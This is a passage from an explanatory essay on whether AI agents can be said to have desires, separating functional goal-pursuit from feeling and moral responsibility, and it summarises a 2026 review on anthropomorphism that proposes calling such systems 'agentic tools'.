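The last three rows still matter for other purposes. Whether an agent can be held responsible for what it does affects whom the choir should blame for a double booking, and whether it feels anything may affect how people ought to treat it. But someone who insists that real desire requires feeling can accept every experiment on how agents pursue results and use a word other than "desire" for what researchers found.

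Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of why people see minds in machines. They find no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality, and they warn that fluent language gives an impression of a mind, much as a cloud can give the impression of a face. They still accept describing AI systems in terms of goals, provided that we understand these descriptions functionally. They propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue the goals people specify with some independence, while its objectives and limits still come from human design and use. They don't assume that such a system has human-like intentions, motivations or moral responsibility.
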